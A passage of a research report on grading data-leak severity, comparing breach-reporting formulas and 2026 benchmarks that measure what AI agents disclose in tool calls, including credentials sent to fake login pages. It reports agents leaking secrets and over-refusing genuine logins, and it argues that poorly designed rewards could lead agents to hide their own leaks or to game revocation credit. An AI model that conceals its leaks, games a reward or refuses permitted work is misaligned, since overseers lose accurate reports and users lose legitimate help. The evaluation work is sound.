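For a loss of confidentiality, the form lists three likely consequences: disclosure beyond what the privacy policy or the law allows, linking with other information about the same people, and use for other or unlawful purposes. The organisation can also describe other consequences. A separate list covers the possible impact on people, including identity theft, fraud, discrimination, damage to reputation, and physical or mental harm. The organisation rates the worst impact as minor, moderate or severe.

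The organisation considers the likelihood of harm only in a later field, where it states whether the breach is likely to put people at risk or at high risk. It has to explain its method, but the Board doesn't prescribe one, so the organisation could use ENISA's formula.

The form lists user credentials, biometric data and national identity numbers as separate types of data, so the company could report everything in the posted log. It also has separate fields for the number of people and the number of records, with a warning that 100 types of data about five people may not carry the same risk as five types about 100 people.

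The fields for exposure are more detailed than those in any of the formulas. The organisation gives the start and end of the breach and states whether outsiders obtained the data, probably did, or did not. It must also state whether encryption still protects the data or someone might have the decryption key. The end date could be misleading if the company entered minute 20 for the identity numbers, because their exposure has no end.

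For altered data, the EDPB's form separates reversible from irreversible damage, and for unavailable data, it separates temporary from permanent loss. It makes no such distinction for disclosed data. A company would report rotation in a free-text field about the measures taken and how far they resolve the issue. It could explain there that it revoked the storage key but that the identity numbers are still exposed, a situation none of the formulas has a term for. Rotation could also support a claim that the company need not warn people under Article 34.

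| Method | Blast radius | Exposure | Revocability | Reported testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA: DPC × EI + CB | Type of data a credential opens, with a flag for over 100 people | Audience, but not duration | Only through data known to be invalid | Test cases, without results |
| ICO: DPC + EI + CB | Type of data | Audience, but not duration | None | None |
| FIRST: CVSS 4.0 lookup table | Impact on the first system and on subsequent systems | Known attacks and tools, but not duration | None. Recovery concerns service and doesn't affect the score | Experts' comparisons |
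| RedHunt Labs: four tiers | Access, scope and type of data | None | Whether the credential still works | None |
| Rudneva: sum of six scores | Four overlapping scores | Duration and ease of discovery | None | Two worked examples |
| EDPB: form without a formula | Types of data, systems, and numbers of people and records | Dates, and whether outsiders obtained the data | Free text about measures taken | None |

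## Labelling disclosures in agent tool calls

The formulas and forms above help people grade a leak after it happens. Developers who train or test an AI agent need labels for thousands of tool calls, so they usually have a program assign them. In 2026 several research groups published ways to measure what agents disclose, and some weight each disclosure by how sensitive the information is.

### Three ways to weight a disclosure

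*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) defines a score that adds up the weights of everything an agent leaked. A Social Security number or a diagnosis has a weight of 1.0, a credit card number 0.95, salary and other financial data 0.8, and an email address or phone number 0.5. The list includes no passwords or API keys.

These weights don't reflect revocability. The weights for a card number, which a bank can block the same day it leaks, and a diagnosis, which nobody can change, differ by only 0.05. The weights don't affect the paper's main results, because the researchers' logs recorded whether an agent leaked something through each channel but not which fields it leaked.

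Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, present a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and removes personal data that the tool doesn't need. To measure how much a call exposes, they sort personal data into ten categories with sensitivity levels from 1 to 4, loosely following the GDPR. Health, finances and direct identifiers are at level 4, street addresses and family relationships at 3, habits and schedules at 2, and facts that a reader could only infer from context at 1. For each item of personal data in a call, they calculate

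sensitivity × exposure × necessity

and add up the results. Exposure depends on the recipient and ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no contract covering the data. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field that contains the item, and 1 if it doesn't.

In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near their cancer clinic, and the agent sends an outside weather service the clinic's name, street address and postcode. The clinic's name reveals something about the user's health, so it scores 4. The other two items score 3 each, for a total of 10. The program replaces all three with the name of the city, which the service needs, and the total falls to 0.

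An email address has the same level here as a Social Security number, whereas El Yagoubi and colleagues give it half the weight. The exposure factor resembles ENISA's points for the audience, but the formula does not account for revocation.

Li and Xu changed the formula's weights 110 times, and the ranking of the privacy methods they were comparing stayed the same every time. That supports using the formula to compare methods, but not to grade a single call. When three language models rated the harm in 73 calls, their ratings had almost no correlation with the formula's results (0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement), even after Li and Xu changed how the formula treated emails and messages. They point out that the models rated nearly every call as very harmful, which left little variation to match.

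Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, measure a rate instead of a total. For each tool call, they identify the private facts in the task that the tool doesn't need, which they call forbidden. Their severity-weighted leakage rate is

SWLR = Σ *w*ⱼ*D*ⱼₖ*F*ⱼₖ / Σ *w*ⱼ*F*ⱼₖ

where both sums run over every private fact *j* and every tool call *k*. *F*ⱼₖ is 1 if the fact is forbidden in that call and 0 otherwise. *D*ⱼₖ is 1 if the agent included the fact and 0 otherwise. The severity weight *w*ⱼ can be any positive number.

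Suppose an agent makes one call to create a ticket that needs none of four private facts. The API key and identity number each have an illustrative weight of 4, and the phone number and job title each have an illustrative weight of 1. If the agent includes the phone number and job title, the weighted disclosure rate is (1 + 1) / (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 20%. If it includes only the API key, the rate is 4/10 = 40%, although it disclosed fewer facts. Without the weights, the rates would be 50% and 25%.

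A rate can also fail to reflect how serious a leak was. If a task has only one forbidden fact, disclosing it gives a rate of 100%, whether the fact is an API key (4/4) or a job title. The weights affect the rate only when a task has several forbidden facts.

None of the three schemes has a term for revocability, and one of Hu and colleagues' test cases shows why this matters. An agent running GPT-5.5 had to deal with an API key committed to a repository by mistake. The agent completed the steps for rotating the key and fixing the fault. It then copied the key, the address of the production database and a description of the fault into a report and a note to the engineering team, neither of which needed these details. If the rotation had worked, the old key no longer opened anything, but the database address was probably still correct. The benchmark gives the key the same weight before and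 after rotation.

### Authorisation before severity

Before rating the severity of a leak, a grader has to establish that one occurred, which depends on who is allowed to receive the secret. An agent that sends a password to the right login page hasn't leaked it, however valuable the account is. If a benchmark gave every transmitted password the maximum severity, an agent would lose points for logging in at its user's request.

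The same fact can be authorised for one tool and forbidden for another. In a hospital task from Hu and colleagues, the tool that registers a patient needs the symptoms, but the tool that takes the payment doesn't. Each label therefore has to cover a specific fact sent to a specific recipient. One label per tool, as in POLAR, can't make that distinction.

People seem to make these judgements fairly consistently. Two annotators independently relabelled 21,994 pairs of facts and tools from Hu and colleagues' benchmark as authorised or forbidden, and agreed on 93.1%. For AgentLeak, two experts in each field (health, finance, law and business) rated which private facts a task required. In a typical task, the agent received 29 private facts and needed three of them.

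### What agents disclose

Hu and colleagues tested nine agents on 2,150 cases, writing 1,150 themselves and adapting 1,000 from existing tests of tool use. On the new cases, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing their tasks, but they also made between 16.5% and 28.6% of the possible forbidden disclosures.

Agents disclosed the most in tickets, where they made 51% of the possible forbidden disclosures. In handoffs, the notes that pass a task to another team, they made 35%. More than 80% of the free-text "message", "description" and "work_notes" fields that agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact. Agents tended to summarise everything they had seen in the task, whether or not the reader needed it. The agent in the issue-tracker example made the same kind of mistake, but a public tracker has a much larger audience than an internal ticket.

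The agents disclosed some kinds of forbidden information more often than others. They made 3% of the possible forbidden disclosures for government identifiers and 32% for medical facts. The rates also differed between two security-related categories, with 9% for what Hu and colleagues call "secret" and 41% for "security-sensitive" information.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They tested 12 agents, each a combination of a language model and the software that lets it use tools. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. When they ran each task five times, the share that leaked at least once rose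 by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they should have protected and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of the Social Security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card information. Agents based on Claude and GPT-6 models generally protected passwords better than contextual facts such as preferences and booking details. Agents may be most careful with information that looks like a typical secret. Revocability doesn't explain the pattern well, because the agents leaked Social Security numbers more often than card details, which are much easier to replace.

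These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. They also scored each leak as yes or no, without weighting it by severity. Part of the gap between preferences and card numbers may come from disagreement about what counts as a leak. A person who checked a sample of the protected facts agreed with 94.3% of the labels, but thought an agent could reasonably tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences.

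The measured leakage rate also depends on where researchers look. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested systems in which several agents share a task. They found that 27.2% of runs leaked private data in the final output, but 68.8% leaked it in messages between the agents. They count any data the task doesn't require as a leak, even inside the system, because logs and shared memory could later expose it to outsiders. Under this report's definition, such a message is a leak only if an unauthorised person can read it. Even then, far fewer people can usually read it than a public post, and a single leakage rate doesn't reflect that difference.

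### Passwords on fake login pages

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give credentials to impostors. They invented 15 online services and made fake login pages with warning signs such as a misspelt address or a browser warning. For each fake page, they created a matching task with the genuine page, so an agent couldn't do well by always refusing to log in. They counted a leak when an agent submitted any of the user's invented passwords or personal details to an unauthorised page, regardless of how the agent described its actions.

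All seven models leaked information. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%, and the agents left 0.1% to 13.7% of genuine logins undone. When the agents only had to sort through an inbox, they leaked less but also left more genuine requests undone. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine requests it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

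A destination was authorised only if it had the official address and a secure connection, so a password sent to the right address without encryption counted as a leak. When asked to log in, Opus 4.8 made this mistake in 90.6% of the cases that tested for it, which accounts for more than a third of its leaks in that setting. The intended company would have received the password each time, and a stranger would have obtained it only by watching the connection, whereas a password typed into a thief's page goes straight to the thief. Recording who could read each password would distinguish these two careless mistakes, which a leak rate counts the same way.

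Ahmed and colleagues also report a "recovery" rate for tasks in which a fake message concerns something the user does need to deal with, such as a bill. The agent recovers if it ignores the fake link, finds the genuine site and logs in there without leaking anything. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, at 27.7%. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in these tasks but never recovered. If an agent gave the password to the fake page and then logged in to the real one, the researchers counted a leak. They gave no credit for warning the user or changing the password afterwards, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well agents respond to their own leaks.

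### Why a before-and-after comparison misses a leak

Researchers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where mistakes do no real harm. They can score a test by comparing the sandbox's data before and after the agent acts. Hu and colleagues describe τ-bench, a well-known benchmark that checks the final state of a database.

Comparing the sandbox's state at the start and end of a test works well for a deleted file or a wrong booking, but it can miss a leak. If an agent posts a key on a simulated issue tracker and then deletes the post, the tracker's contents are the same at the end as at the start, so the comparison finds no damage. If the post remains, the comparison finds it, but the test still has to check whether it contains a secret and who can read it. An agent could also send a secret to an outside server without changing anything in the sandbox.

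Recording the contents of every tool call is more reliable. Hu and colleagues' simulated services log everything an agent sends them. Ahmed and colleagues compare each submitted value with the list of the user's invented details. Exact comparison is enough for a password, which is useful only if every character is right, but it can miss a diagnosis that an agent rephrases. El Yagoubi and colleagues planted unique markers in their test data and found that searching for the markers caught only 8% of leaks. To catch the many paraphrased leaks, they needed a language model to judge whether a text revealed the protected fact.

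A tool call is better evidence of what an agent did than an alert from a decoy key. If a tester gave an agent a decoy key and the agent posted it on a real website, an alert would show that a stranger had tried the key, but not whether anyone had copied it. If the label depended on the alert, the post would count as harmful only when someone tried the key before the test ended.

### Labelling the action and the response

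Suppose two agents post the same key on the same public page, and a stranger copies only the first. The second agent was luckier, but its decision was no better, and training that gave it a higher reward would be rewarding luck. The label for an action should therefore depend on what the agent could have known when it made the call:

- what secrets the text contained
- who was authorised to have them
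- who would be able to read the text
- how easily someone could revoke each secret.

The access a secret gives is harder to judge in advance. An agent can see that a log contains a storage key, but may be unable to tell that the storage includes a backup with a database password. The label could include whatever a reasonable check would have shown, such as the permissions listed in the company's settings. If a published Google Maps key later gains access to Gemini, the key's incident report should be updated, but the label on the tool call that published it should stay the same.

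All three disclosures in the issue-tracker post are irreversible, so the label needs a separate field for revocability to show that the company could disable the key but not the identity numbers.

The agent's response to a leak should have its own label. It could record whether the agent stopped, reported the leak promptly, accurately described what it had disclosed, and revoked the key if it had permission. Reporting is valuable even when nobody can revoke the secret, because a company can't warn 40 customers about a leak it doesn't know about. In the issue-tracker example, the company's staff limited the harm by doing all the repair work, so the agent would get no credit for the response.

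### What different scores could teach

If developers use these labels as training rewards, the scoring rule could change how agents behave. The benchmarks above test existing models and don't train any on different scoring rules, so the discussion below relies on argument rather than experimental evidence.

If rotating a leaked key restored all the points deducted for the leak, an agent would score the same for leaking and rotating as for never leaking. It would have no incentive to check a log before posting it. If the check took extra steps and training also rewarded speed, skipping it would score higher.

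If reporting a leak earned nothing, an agent that had leaked a key might score higher by staying silent, because a report would turn a possible penalty into a certain one. Suppose a leak costs *L* points, the developer detects an unreported leak with probability *q*, and a report earns back *R* points. An agent that leaks and reports scores *R* − *L*, while one that leaks and stays silent scores −*qL* on average. For reporting to beat silence, and for not leaking to beat both, the credit has to satisfy

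(1 − *q*)*L* < *R* < *L*

If the penalty for a leak is 10 points and the developer detects 70% of unreported leaks, the credit for reporting must be between 3 and 10 points. With a credit of 5, an agent scores 0 for not leaking, −5 for leaking and reporting it, and −7 on average for leaking and staying silent.

If the developer detects only 10% of unreported leaks, the credit for reporting has to be more than 9 of the 10 points. A reported leak then loses the agent less than 1 point, which may be too little to discourage carelessness. Better detection lets a developer reward honesty and still penalise the leak. The developer should also give credit for revocation only after testing that the old key has stopped working. Otherwise, an agent could earn that credit by issuing a new key and leaving the old one active.

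Giving every disclosure the maximum severity could teach agents to refuse legitimate logins, even if the labels correctly treated genuine login pages as authorised. Suppose a successful login earns 1 point, a leak loses 100, and a refusal scores 0. If a page is 95% likely to be genuine, logging in scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or about −4 points on average, so refusing is the better choice. The developer could prevent this by penalising unnecessary refusals or rewarding the agent for checking the address.

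Ahmed and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when they changed the wording of requests. Cautious wording in login requests cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate by 50.5 percentage points compared with neutral wording, but it also cut the share of genuine logins the model completed by 46.9 points. In the inbox tasks, the five commercial models completed no more than 4.2% of genuine requests when the wording was cautious.

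Agents did better when the researchers gave them the official address and told them to compare it with the page they were on. When the user had asked for a login, five of the seven models leaked less with this help and completed more genuine logins. This suggests that rewarding a correct check of the recipient would work better than penalising disclosure more heavily, although changing a prompt and changing training may have different effects.

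### Grading the issue-tracker post

For the agent's public post, suppose that the company stored a plain face embedding and that its customer database accepted connections from the internet. A record with separate fields might look like this:

| Field | Storage key | 40 names and identity numbers | Face template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised recipient | The company's own programs | Staff who handle the accounts | The company's login system |
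| Reach | Photos, a backup, 30,000 customer records and the email service | Fraud against 40 people, and links between their records | Recognition or impersonation of one person |
| Audience | Anyone, for 20 minutes | Anyone, for 20 minutes | Anyone, for 20 minutes |
| Window | At least 45 minutes | No end | No end |
| Revocability | The company can revoke it within minutes | The government may replace a number, but slowly and in few cases | Nobody can change the face, but the company can strengthen its login check |
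| Residual harm if a stranger has a copy | Misuse of data taken before revocation, and of further secrets until staff change them | Fraud wherever an institution accepts the number as proof of identity | Recognition of the customer, possibly for life |
| Confidence | High about what the key opened, low about whether anyone copied it | High about what the post contained, low about whether anyone copied it | Moderate about misuse of the template, low about whether anyone copied it |

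None of the authorised recipients needed a public post, so all three disclosures are leaks. The label for the agent's action could use the recipient, the tracker's openness, the revocability, and as much of the reach as the agent could have checked. It couldn't use the 20 or 45 minutes, because those times depended on how quickly people responded.

Developers often need one number for each item. They can count the people a stranger could harm if nobody responded to the leak. Or they can multiply the number of people still at risk after the response by the chance that a stranger has their data. For the identity numbers and the template, that chance is 60%, from the earlier illustrative estimate for a post left up for 20 minutes. For the key, it is the chance that a stranger took the customer records before the company cut off access.

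| Rule | Storage key | Identity numbers | Face template | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People a stranger could harm if nobody responded | 30,000 | 40 | 1 | Key, numbers, template |
| Expected people still at risk, if complete logs show that nobody used the key | 0 | 24 | 0.6 | Numbers, template, key |
| Expected people still at risk, if there is a 1% chance that a stranger took the records | 300 | 24 | 0.6 | Key, numbers, template |

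The key moves from first to last only when the company can rule out that anyone used it. Even a small doubt puts it back in first place, because it gave access to so many records. It ranks below the identity numbers only if the chance that a stranger took the records is less than 24 ÷ 30,000, or 0.08%. Revoking the key doesn't show that the chance is that low, so the company would also need complete logs.

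Both rules count every person equally, which tends to rank leaks that affect many people above those that do lasting harm to one. To rank the face template above the identity numbers, a grader would have to give one template more than 40 times the weight of one identity number.

The second rule can help the company decide whom to warn, but it is a poor training signal for the agent. If the company had taken three days to revoke the key, a stranger would have had longer to take the customer records, and the agent's score could have been far worse for the same post.
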